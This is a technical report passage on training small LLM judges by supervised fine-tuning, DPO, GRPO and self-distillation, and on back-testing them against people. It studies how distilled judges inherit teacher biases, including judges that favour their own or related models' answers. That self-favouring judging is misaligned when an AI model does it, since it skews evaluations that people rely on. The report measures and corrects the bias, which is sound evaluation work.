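$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

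Here $x$ is the pair being judged, $y^+$ is a correct judgment of it, and $y^-$ is an incorrect one. Both judgments include their reasoning. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss ties the model to the frozen copy. Singh and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1.

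At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the correct judgment and halves that of the incorrect one. The expression inside $\sigma$ becomes 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. Training can lower the loss by making either the correct judgment more likely or the incorrect one less likely.

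Each pair needs at least one correct and one incorrect judgment from the teacher. Singh and colleagues dropped all other pairs, including from the supervised fine-tuning data, so that both methods trained on the same inputs. This removes the pairs that GPT-4o always got right and those it always got wrong, which may include the pairs where a judge's accuracy most needs improving.

A team can sometimes check a teacher model's ratings indirectly. In *SRR-Judge*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that rates each step an AI agent takes while searching the web for an answer. Single steps have no answer key, so DeepSeek-V3.1 rated each one five times and the most common rating became the label. The team then averaged the ratings over each search and discarded searches where the average conflicted with whether the final answer was right.

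The average ratings of the resulting 32-billion-parameter judge had a correlation of 0.48 with final correctness, higher than its teacher's. Some of that lead is to be expected, since the filter kept exactly the ratings that matched the final result.

### Reinforcement learning on known verdicts

Reinforcement learning can do without a teacher's written judgments. The model writes its own reasoning and verdict, and a program gives it a reward if the verdict matches the known one. Many recent judges use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model judges the same pair several times, and the algorithm compares each judgment's reward with the rest of the group:

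$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s + \eta}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for judgment $i$, $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\eta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Judgments with a positive $A_i$ become more likely, and those with a negative one become less likely.

Suppose six of the eight judgments of a pair are correct and earn 1, while the other two earn 0. Then $A_i$ is about +0.58 for each correct judgment and about −1.73 for each incorrect one. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero, so the model learns only from pairs that it judges correctly some of the time.

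The method still needs known verdicts. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced them by creating answers that should be worse. For 17,000 user requests, a language model altered each request and answered the altered version. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer was one that reached the wrong result. The altered requests are easy to make, but a judge trained on them may learn to notice slightly off-topic answers and still miss other faults.

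EvalPlanner, an earlier judge, was trained on the same 22,000 pairs with two rounds of DPO. At 8 billion parameters, EvalPlanner scored 54.1% and J1 scored 59.8% on a benchmark that combines human preferences with checkable questions. The untrained model scored 55.5%, so DPO had slightly lowered its score. The gap between the judges was smaller at 70 billion parameters, where EvalPlanner scored 67.9% and J1 scored 69.6%. On RewardBench, the larger EvalPlanner was half a point ahead.

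Whitehouse and colleagues also tried rewarding the judge only when it was right in both answer orders. On the checkable questions, this raised the small judge's consistent accuracy from 39.1% to 43.9%, while its accuracy in a single order fell by less than one percentage point.

They then trained a pointwise judge from the same pairs. It scored the two answers separately and earned a reward if the better answer got the higher score, so no one had to supply numerical scores. Its consistent accuracy was 53.8%, with ties on another 9.4% of pairs. Excluding ties, it was right 59% of the time, about the same as the pairwise judge when that judge saw each pair in only one order. At this size, the pointwise judge seems to do better because answer order doesn't affect it, not because it is better at telling good answers from bad.

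#### A comparison on JudgeLM's data

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using the same model and JudgeLM's training set for both. During reinforcement learning, the judge gets 1 point for correct formatting, and 2 if its scores put the answers in the same order as GPT-4's (otherwise it loses 1.5). It gets up to 1 more for matching GPT-4's actual scores, and 0.2 if it has the order right and the gap between its scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's.

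If GPT-4 gave scores of 8 and 5, a judge that gives the same scores gets a reward of 4.2. A judge that gives 9 and 5 gets 3.8, and one that gives 7 and 5 gets 3.6. The last two judges are each off by one point, but the one that exaggerates the difference between the scores gets the higher reward.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement with GPT-4 on JudgeLM's test | Agreement with people on PandaLM's test |
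|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 76.9% | 64.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 73.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 78.3% |

The two methods were less than two points apart on JudgeLM's test, but reinforcement learning led by almost five on PandaLM's test, which has different questions and human labels. The pattern was clearer with a 3-billion-parameter model, where reinforcement learning led by 0.1 points on JudgeLM's test and seven on PandaLM's.

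Some of the gain could come from reasoning, because the model trained with reinforcement learning reasons before it gives scores, while JudgeLM's examples put the scores first. Using an extra reward to lengthen the reasoning left agreement with people unchanged and lowered the F1 score, a measure of how well the judge identifies each type of verdict, from 75.1 to 71.3.

This judge still depends on a teacher model, because the "known" verdicts in JudgeLM's data come from GPT-4. Reinforcement learning changes how the judge learns those verdicts but doesn't make them more accurate.

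### Recipes from 2026

Recent work combines these methods or looks for more informative feedback than a single correct verdict.

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used all three methods in turn, on about 16,000 examples built from records like JudgeLM's. Supervised fine-tuning first taught the model to follow grading criteria in the prompt. Each DPO example had a good and a bad judgment of the same two answers after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a different order, length or layout. GRPO then rewarded the judge for reaching the same conclusion whether it compared two answers or scored them separately.

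The finished 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with people on 76.8% of PandaLM's test, compared with 69.6% for the untrained model. Any two of the three training stages gave most of this improvement. Agreement was 74.1% without supervised fine-tuning, 75.7% without DPO and 74.5% without GRPO.

A different approach starts from the comments that people write when they choose between answers. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, argue that a reward for the final verdict gives little guidance when the difficulty lies in choosing what to judge by. Their training data includes one or two sentences from a person explaining each preference. A model that has read the explanation acts as the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. The student writes a judgment, and training moves its probabilities for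 each next token towards the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t, z)\big)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus what the student has written so far, $T$ is the length of the judgment, $z$ is the human explanation, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In one example, the student gave a probability of 0.83 to judging a story mainly on "originality". The human explanation stressed verifiable facts, and the model that had read it gave more weight to words such as "correctness" and "fidelity".

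Hong and colleagues found that it helped to train on only some of the tokens. At some points the explanation makes the teacher settle on one particular word, and at others it makes the teacher consider more alternatives. They kept the 30% of tokens with the strongest tendency towards more alternatives, on the theory that the rest encourage the student to memorise wordings. These are the results for a 30-billion-parameter model trained on the same data each time:

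| Training method | Chat | Factuality | Mathematics | Average of two benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 74.1% | 71.8% | 87.4% | 80.3% |
| Self-distillation, all tokens | 76.7% | 78.5% | 81.4% | 80.2% |
| Self-distillation, selected tokens | 80.5% | 79.2% | 84.2% | 82.5% |

Self-distillation was better on chat and factuality, while reinforcement learning was better on mathematics, where the standard is obvious and the judge only has to apply it carefully. The overall lead is less certain, because keeping 50% or 70% of the tokens gave averages of only 80.7% and 80.6%, and the 30% setting was the best of those tried on the same benchmarks. But 30% was also best for a 4-billion-parameter model, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

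The methods differ in what a team has to collect before training:

| Method | Needed from a teacher model | Needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, as in JudgeLM | A verdict for every item, with reasons if the judge is to write them | Nothing |
| Supervised fine-tuning on checked judgments | At least one correct judgment per item | Known verdicts |
| DPO | A correct and an incorrect judgment per item | Known verdicts |
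| Reinforcement learning | Nothing, unless the teacher supplies the verdicts | Known verdicts |
| Self-distillation from comments | Nothing | Human preferences with short explanations |

For open-ended questions with no answer key, the known verdicts usually have to come from people or a stronger model. A team that relies on a stronger model risks copying that model's biases, whichever method the team uses.

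### Choosing answers, questions and prompts

The choice of training data affects how useful the judge will be on anything other than its own test set.

#### Answers from several generators

Zhu and colleagues suggest that answers from stronger closed models would have added variety to JudgeLM's training data. Judges tend to need retraining as the models they judge improve.

When answers are paired at random, the two often come from models of very different quality, so a judge can do well just by recognising a model's style. Singh and colleagues avoided this by taking both answers in a pair from the same model, so that style gave little indication of which was correct. They also left out answers written by the model they were training, since models can recognise their own writing and may favour it.

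Using several generators also gives a better spread of difficulty. A generator can only produce a pair with one correct and one incorrect answer if it sometimes gets the question right and sometimes gets it wrong. This excludes questions that are too hard for a weak generator or too easy for a strong one, so a dataset built from one generator would mostly contain questions close to the limit of that generator's ability. After 20 attempts at each exam question, Llama-3.3-70B had mixed results on only 34% of the questions, compared with 79% for Qwen-2-7B.

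#### A wide range of questions and grades

JudgeLM's training and validation questions come from the same 19 categories. Writing makes up 12.5% of the validation set and roleplay only 1.5%, but the largest version's agreement with GPT-4 was between 86% and 89% in all five categories that Zhu and colleagues reported separately, including roleplay. Unfamiliar categories are a better test, and about half of PandaLM's test set consists of tasks that JudgeLM's categories don't cover, such as summarising and business questions.

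Rare grades need extra training examples. Zhang and colleagues had only nine steps with the lowest rating, so they paired search histories with unrelated next steps and had DeepSeek-V3.1 grade the results, which produced 10,000 more examples. Unrelated steps are easy to spot, so a judge trained on them may still miss a bad step that looks plausible.

Duplicate rows can distort both training and testing. Hong and colleagues found that about 35% of the rows they had selected from HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset of human preferences, were exact copies of other rows. After they removed the copies within each split, 918 of about 1,553 validation rows still appeared in the training set. A judge tested on that validation set could have scored well by memorizing answers from the training set.

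#### More than one prompt format

JudgeLM was trained on two main prompt templates, one with a reference and one without. That probably contributed to the poor results Huang and colleagues got when they gave it new instructions. Yang and colleagues' judge was trained on prompts with explicit criteria, in both pairwise and pointwise form, so its training did more to encourage following the instructions.

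The prompts given to the generators matter too. Singh and colleagues rotated four templates for the mathematics problems so that the judge would see answers laid out in different ways.

References in real use are also messier than those in a training set. When Zhu and colleagues hid the reference answer inside an unrelated 400-word paragraph, the largest JudgeLM's agreement with GPT-4 fell from 89.3% to 85.6%. A judge that will work from retrieved documents should probably train on some examples where the reference is surrounded by unrelated text.

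## Errors a judge copies from its teacher

A judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts can learn GPT-4's biases too, such as a preference for GPT-4's own answers.

### Why some errors carry over

Suppose a teacher misjudges 10% of pairs at random. Nothing in the answers predicts those mistakes, so the student can't learn a rule that reproduces them, and it may end up more accurate than the teacher. If the mistakes instead all favour answers with many citations, the student can see the citations and lower its training loss by preferring them too. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026), a statistical study of this kind of training, draws the same distinction between a teacher's noise and its systematic errors.

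Both effects appear in other fields. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) describes a search model that ranked results better than its teacher, according to a judge that had no part in the training. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compared 30 distilled particle-physics classifiers with the same models trained without a teacher. In all 30 comparisons, the distilled version repeated more of the teacher's mistakes.

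A teacher's leanings can spread through data that seems unrelated to them. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), small models picked up a teacher's leaning towards one demographic group's opinions from task answers that contained no opinions.

Testing a judge against its teacher can't reveal the errors it copied, and can even favour the worse judge. Suppose the teacher, GPT-4, is right on 90 of 100 test pairs and wrongly prefers its own answer on the other 10. A perfect copy agrees with GPT-4 on all 100 pairs but with careful people on only 90. A judge that learned everything except the bias agrees with GPT-4 on 90 pairs and with careful people on all 100.

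### Favour for the teacher's own answers

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured this problem directly in distilled judges. Teacher preference bias occurs when a judge compares the teacher's answer with an unrelated model's and picks the teacher's much more often than it deserves:

$$P(y_s = y_T) \gg P(y^* = y_T)$$

Here $y_s$ is the answer the distilled judge picks, $y^*$ is the better answer, and $y_T$ is the teacher's.

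Researchers trained Mistral-7B on answer pairs from Auto-J's data, once with GPT-4's judgments and once with GPT-3.5's. The main test used pairs from OffsetBias, a benchmark of judges' biases. In these pairs, GPT-4 wrote a deliberately worse answer, for example when prompted to go off topic or include factual errors, and another model wrote the better one.

Before training, Mistral-7B chose the better answer in 32.2% of pairs. That fell to 26.9% after training with GPT-3.5 as the teacher, and to 18.2% with GPT-4. But training with GPT-4 also raised agreement with people on MT-Bench from 57.1% to 70.0%, so a team that checked only MT-Bench would have missed the decline.

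OffsetBias is an extreme test on which even the untrained model did worse than guessing, so some of the drop may reflect a general tendency to prefer polished but bad answers. Liu and colleagues also compared judges' choices with human votes on ordinary MT-Bench pairs that included a GPT-4 answer, and reported the same bias.

The bias comes partly from the teacher's written reasons. When the researchers kept only training pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had picked the same winner, the gap between the two judges on OffsetBias shrank from 8.7 points to 5.0. With a second training set, the gap grew from 6.1 points to 7.3. GPT-4's reasons often favored features typical of its own writing, such as extensive citations. In one case, a judge trained on such reasons preferred a vivid, knowledgeable answer that was off topic.

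### Correcting the training data with a second model

Liu and colleagues' remedy, AGDe-Judge, adds a cheaper assistant model with no special preference for the teacher's answers. They tried GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B as the assistant.

The assistant judges the same training pairs as GPT-4. The team then uses DPO to train another small model on pairs where the two agree, this time learning to prefer the better answer itself rather than a correct judgment. That model gives every training pair a margin:

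$$t = \log \frac{\pi(a_w \mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_w \mid q)} - \log \frac{\pi(a_l \mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_l \mid q)}$$

where $q$ is the question, $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the labelled winner and loser, $\pi$ is the trained model and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before training. A small or negative margin suggests a doubtful label, and the team drops pairs below a threshold. For the remaining pairs, the assistant lists serious flaws in both answers and rewrites the reasons to take account of them. The judge then trains on the corrected data.

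These are the results with Qwen2.5-7B as the assistant:

| Version of Mistral-7B | OffsetBias | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2% | 57.1% | 83.5% |
| Taught by GPT-4 | 18.2% | 70.0% | 96.2% |
| Taught by Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Taught by both, data simply mixed | 33.5% | 71.6% | 92.6% |
| Average of the two judges' weights | 34.0% | 72.0% | 94.2% |
| AGDe-Judge | 37.3% | 71.6% | 94.5% |

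With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, AGDe-Judge scored 39.1% on OffsetBias. This was more than double the GPT-4-taught judge's score, but it still picked GPT-4's deliberately bad answer in most pairs. Much of the gain with Qwen came from using a different teacher, since the judge taught by Qwen alone scored 36.0%.

The method's results also depend heavily on the margin threshold. With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, a threshold of 5 gave the 39.1%, while thresholds of 0 and 10 gave 27.7% and 23.9%. A team would need human-labelled data to find a good threshold, and the best one may differ for another teacher.

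### Preference leakage

A generator can be related to a judge without being its teacher. Many models learn from answers that a stronger model wrote and pick up its style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines whether judges give inflated scores to related generators. The paper calls the model that wrote the training answers the "data generator", but this report uses "source model" to avoid confusion with the generator being judged.

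The source model and the judge can be related in three ways. They can be the same model, one can inherit from the other through fine-tuning or training on its output, or they can belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. They used the base versions of both models, which had no earlier instruction training that might have included another model's answers. The three source models then judged pairs of these trained copies on two sets of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

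The preference leakage score compares two judges, $i$ and $j$, on the generators trained on their answers:

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}$$

On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own student, the generator trained on its answers, a win rate of 55.1%, while Gemini gave that student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave that student 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above their average, 54.05%. The score for how much the two judges favor their own students is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%.

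Scores for the different relations were as follows:

| Source model and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance test, one Mistral model was trained on the judge's answers, and a second was trained on new answers the first one wrote. The judge's style survived both rounds of training.

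All five rows come from Mistral-7B and the GPT and Gemini families, so the results may not hold for other models. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the judges, the average score was close to zero (−0.1% with Mistral and 1.7% with Qwen). Because the score includes no human standard, it can't show which judge is wrong, only that each judge rates its own student more favorably than the other judge does.

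Style explains part of the effect. In a later run with GPT and Gemini judges, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers when asked, so removing model names is unlikely to help much. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding names removed only about 8% of judges' preference for their own answers.

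### What is known about distilled judges

Liu and colleagues tested distilled judges, but Li and colleagues tested only prompted ones. A judge distilled from GPT-4o seems likely to inflate the scores of a model trained on GPT-4o's answers, because the judge may have inherited GPT-4o's preferences and the model its style, but this is an inference from two separate results. Li and colleagues' definition of inheritance includes a judge descended from the source model, but they tested only a source model descended from the judge.

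A distilled judge can also inherit preferences from its own base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*) used the same human preferences to train reward models, which score answers without writing a judgment, from different base models. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, models built on Llama ranked words about achievement and freedom higher than models built on Gemma did, and words about love and friendship lower. Bringing the two groups close together took about 100,000 preference pairs. Judges that write out verdicts may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to record a judge's base model as well as its teacher.

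### Checking a judge's ancestry

The team begins the check by listing the teacher, the judge and every generator, along with each one's base model and any model whose answers or verdicts were used to train it. For JudgeLM, the list would show that Vicuna is both the judge's base model and one of the generators. It would also show that Vicuna and Alpaca, another generator, were trained on output from GPT models, the same family as the teacher.

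Developers often don't disclose which teacher a model learned from, but shared mistakes can suggest a common origin. If two models each miss 10% of easy questions independently, they should both miss the same question about 1% of the time. If they both miss 5% of the questions, they may have a common origin. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* and applied it to 18 models. The more mistakes a judge shared with a model, the more of that model's wrong answers it tended to accept (a correlation of about 0.5). *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that judges favoured models that behaved like them, even after accounting for accuracy.

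Next, people label answers from both related and unrelated generators, without knowing which model wrote them. The following section covers how to run such a comparison. For a pointwise judge, the extra favour for related generators is

$$E = (J_{\mathrm{rel}} - H_{\mathrm{rel}}) - (J_{\mathrm{un}} - H_{\mathrm{un}})$$

where $J$ and $H$ are the judge's and people's average scores. If the judge gives related generators 7.8 and people give them 7.2, the judge is 0.6 points too generous. If it gives unrelated generators 7.0 and people give them 6.8, it is generous there too, by 0.2. The extra favour is 0.4. For a pairwise judge, win rates against the same opponents can replace the scores.

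*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used a regression version of this comparison on 5,364 answers, each rated by three people. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as prompted judges, favoured their own answers and those of related models, while Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

Without human labels, comparing a judge's scores for its own model family with its scores for other models mixes bias with differences in answer quality. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. By that comparison, a Qwen judge favoured Qwen models by 16 points and a Yi judge did not favour Yi models, but Qwen's answers were better on average and Yi's were worse. Each judge scored its own family's answers 7.6 points higher than other judges did.

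A judge's relation to the model it scores is a reason to check for bias, though not proof of it, so it is useful to run an unrelated judge on the same answers in addition to collecting human labels. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents know when not to act, used both checks. Its judge, GPT-5.4, gave GPT-5.5 a score of 52.6%, between the 51.2% and 55.2% given by two unrelated judges. GPT-5.4 also matched people's verdicts on 97.1% of 277 labelled answers, more than either of the other judges.

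Hard questions need a further control because an unsure judge may pick a related model's bad answer by chance. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced a judge's own bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and measured how much the judge's vote probability fell. On one dataset, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average vote probability of 37.6%, but only 4.9 points remained after subtracting the control. Across their experiments, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The same control would make OffsetBias more informative about distilled judges.

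### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy for a new judge is a teacher unrelated to the generators it will grade. Changing the teacher of an existing judge means paying for new labels and training again. The new teacher may also be less capable. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the judge taught by Qwen scored 4.7 points lower on RewardBench than the one taught by GPT-4. The new teacher may also favour some generators' answers, and if the generators come from many families, no teacher will be unrelated to all of them.

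Using two teachers means labelling every pair twice, and it helps only if the teachers differ. Mixing GPT-3.5's judgments with GPT-4's barely changed the OffsetBias score (19.4% against 18.2%), while mixing in Qwen's raised it to 33.5%. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) similarly reports that, for prompted judges, having a second model from the same family check the verdicts recovered only part of the accuracy lost to bias.

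Human labels are the most direct remedy because they don't depend on another model's preferences, but by LinkedIn's figures they cost at least 1.7 times as much as grades from o3. A team that can afford only a few thousand labels could use them for pairs that include an answer from the teacher or a related model, where the teacher's verdicts are most suspect.

Human labels can also correct a judge's verdicts without retraining it. Li and colleagues tested this by prompting GPT-4 to judge pairs that included an answer from a model trained on GPT output. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose the related answer than wrongly rejected it. Adjusting each verdict using similar human-labelled examples cut this difference from 17.8 points to 7.3. A single adjustment for all questions raised it to 20.7, and with a warning in the prompt it was 18.3.

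## Back-testing against a stronger judge and against people

A thorough back-test uses both a stronger judge and people. The stronger judge is cheap enough to run on thousands of items, but without human verdicts the team can't tell whether the two models are right when they agree.

Model judges can agree with each other more often than they agree with people. Zheng and colleagues took 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude judge the same pairs. When both parties picked a winner, the models agreed with one another 94 to 96% of the time and with people 83 to 87% of the time. With ties included, GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with each other on 68% of pairs and with people on 53 or 54%. The gap was smaller for GPT-4, which agreed with each of the other models on 66% of pairs and with people on 64%.

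### Drawing the sample

The back-testing sample should come from the answers the judge grades in use, such as last month's traffic. A validation set split off from the training data has the same kinds of questions and the same generators, so it usually makes the judge look better than it is. The sample must also exclude any item that appears in the training data.

A purely random sample may contain hardly any answers from a new generator or on a rare task. Dividing the traffic by generator, task and difficulty, then drawing enough items from each group, works better. For pairs of answers, difficulty depends largely on how evenly matched the generators are. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so a sample full of unequal pairs would make almost any judge look good. For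 answers scored one at a time, a feature of the task can indicate difficulty. In *How2Everything*, where models write step-by-step instructions, each extra step lowered the odds of a passing grade by about 20%.

If the sample contains more of some groups than the real traffic does, the overall figure needs reweighting:

$$\hat{A} = \sum_h W_h A_h$$

Here $A_h$ is the agreement in group $h$ and $W_h$ is that group's share of real traffic. Suppose hard questions make up 10% of the traffic but half of the sample, and the judge agrees with people on 70% of the hard questions and 90% of the rest. The raw agreement is 80%, and the reweighted agreement is 88%. The team should also report the 70%, because neither average shows how much worse the judge does on hard questions.

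### Collecting the verdicts

Neither the people nor the stronger judge should see the fine-tuned judge's verdict. When expert labellers on MT-Bench disagreed with GPT-4 and were then shown its judgment, they were willing to change their choice in about a third of cases, so showing the verdict would raise agreement without making anyone more accurate. The team should also hide the names of the models that wrote the answers and shuffle the order of the answers.

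Three or more people should label each item, because one person's labels don't show how hard the question is. The labelling instructions need a trial run. *How2Everything* asked people whether a how-to guide contained a critical failure, meaning a fault serious enough to stop the reader from reaching the goal. One example was a guide to selling a share of a flat that left out a legally required 30-day wait.

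In the trial run, many people flagged every difference from the reference answer or overlooked obvious failures in fluent text. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement like kappa that works for more than two people, was only 0.27. Better training materials and a qualification test raised it to 0.59. Agreement on where the first failure occurred was still 0.31, so the project settled for a yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer.

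The final labels for 200 items, made by three people, cost \$3,600, or \$18 an item. Grading with GPT-5 cost about a fifth of a cent an item.

### How2Judge, a worked example

How2Judge is the distilled judge from this project, and the published figures are enough to reconstruct most of a back-test. The team collected about 73,000 verdicts from GPT-5 on the output of 14 models, ranging from partly trained models with 1 billion parameters to GPT-5 itself. GPT-5 graded every item twice, and the team kept only the items on which its two verdicts matched. They then removed anything that overlapped with the 200 human-labelled items and fine-tuned Qwen 3 8B on the rest.

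On those 200 items, How2Judge gave the same verdict as GPT-5 90.5% of the time. Agreement with the majority of the three people was lower for both models:

| Judge | All items | Items where people found a failure | Items where people found none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.0% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| How2Judge | 80.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

These percentages imply the following error table for How2Judge:

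| | How2Judge found a failure | How2Judge found none |
|---|---|---|
| People found a failure | 78 | 20 |
| People found none | 19 | 83 |

Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.805 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500) = 0.61. For GPT-5 it is 0.66. Agreement and kappa should always be computed on the same items with the same rule for ties, or the difference between them will mean very little.

The error table also shows that the mistakes were split almost evenly between the two directions. How2Judge missed 20 failures and raised 19 false alarms, so it passed 103 of the 200 answers, while people passed 102. Its average score was almost exactly right even though about one verdict in five was wrong. A judge that missed 39 failures and raised no false alarms would also agree with people 80.5% of the time, but it would pass 141 answers.

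Since each item has only two possible verdicts, the three agreement figures determine how the mistakes overlap:

| Outcome | Items |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, How2Judge and people all agree | 154 |
| GPT-5 and How2Judge agree, people differ | 27 |
| GPT-5 and people agree, How2Judge differs | 12 |
| How2Judge and people agree, GPT-5 differs | 7 |

How2Judge disagreed with people on 39 items, and GPT-5 agreed with How2Judge on 27 of them. A back-test against GPT-5 alone would have missed more than two thirds of How2Judge's apparent mistakes.

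Some of the 27 may be mistakes by the people. Each person agreed with the others between 84.7% and 88.5% of the time, slightly above GPT-5's 83.0%. The comparison is rough because each person is measured against two others and GPT-5 against the majority of three.

The human-labelled items also left out anything that needed specialist knowledge. How2Judge grades instructions on topics such as industrial equipment and electronics, where its agreement with experts could be quite different from 80.5%.

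### What agreement with the teacher can guarantee

Many teams know how often their judge agrees with its teacher, and roughly how often the teacher agrees with people. When there are only two possible verdicts, these rates limit how often the judge can agree with people.

Let $a$ be the agreement between student and teacher, $b$ the agreement between teacher and people, and $p$ the share of items on which all three agree. The student and the teacher agree against people on $a - p$ of the items, and the teacher and people agree against the student on $b - p$. That leaves $1 - a - b + p$, where the teacher differs from both. With only two possible verdicts, the student and people must then have given the same one. The agreement between student and people is therefore

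$$c = p + (1 - a - b + p) = 1 - a - b + 2p$$

The share $p$ can't be larger than the smaller of $a$ and $b$, and it can't be smaller than $a + b - 1$ or zero. Putting those extremes into the equation gives

$$|a + b - 1| \;\le\; c \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

For How2Judge, $a$ is 0.905 and $b$ is 0.83, so $c$ must lie between 0.735 and 0.925. Of the 200 items, GPT-5 matched people on 166, and How2Judge disagreed with GPT-5 on 19. How2Judge would have matched people on 147 items if GPT-5 had been right on all 19, and on 185 if GPT-5 had been wrong on all 19. It actually matched them on 161.

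A 19-point range is too wide to be very useful. If the teacher agrees with people on 83% of items, the student would have to match the teacher on 97% of items to guarantee 80% agreement with people. The limits hold only when both agreement rates are measured on the same items.

How2Judge agreed with people somewhat more often than the roughly 77% expected if it had copied GPT-5 with random errors. It disagreed with GPT-5 on 21% of the items GPT-5 got wrong and on 7% of those GPT-5 got right. Disagreement between the two models is therefore a useful sign that a verdict is doubtful.

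### JudgeLM and the 82% comparison

JudgeLM's figures are harder to interpret because they come from different datasets. Zhu and colleagues report these for the largest version and its teacher:

| Who is compared | Test data | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-33B with GPT-4 | JudgeLM's validation set | 89.0% |
| JudgeLM-33B with people | PandaLM's test set | 75.2% |
| GPT-4 with people | PandaLM's test set | 66.5% |

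The fall from 89% to 75% has at least two causes. The standard changed from GPT-4's verdicts to people's, and many of the questions were of kinds unfamiliar to the judge. Without GPT-4's verdicts on the same PandaLM items, we can't tell how much each contributed.

JudgeLM's apparent lead of almost nine points over its teacher, GPT-4, on PandaLM's test set may owe more to the prompt or the version of GPT-4 than to JudgeLM. The GPT-4 figure in that comparison comes from the PandaLM paper, and Huang and colleagues later measured a higher score for GPT-4, 75.8%, on the same test set.

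Differences in the data and in the treatment of ties undermine Zhu and colleagues' comparison of JudgeLM's agreement with GPT-4 to the 82% agreement between people on MT-Bench. The 82% leaves out every vote in which either person called a tie, whereas JudgeLM's figure includes ties. With ties included, agreement between people falls to 67%. The MT-Bench answers come from six models replying to 80 two-turn questions, while JudgeLM's come from eleven open models and the reference answers, on 5,000 different tasks.

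The treatment of ties understates how well JudgeLM performs, but judging it against its own teacher overstates it. There is no way to tell which effect is stronger.

The paper's appendix has a much better comparison, which uses one person's labels on JudgeLM's own benchmark as the standard. JudgeLM-33B agreed with those labels 90.7% of the time, GPT-4 84.5% and a second person 79.8%. This supports the claim that JudgeLM matches a person at least as well as another person does, but the standard comes from a single labeller, and the paper doesn't report how many items the second person labelled.

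### Consistency when the answers are swapped

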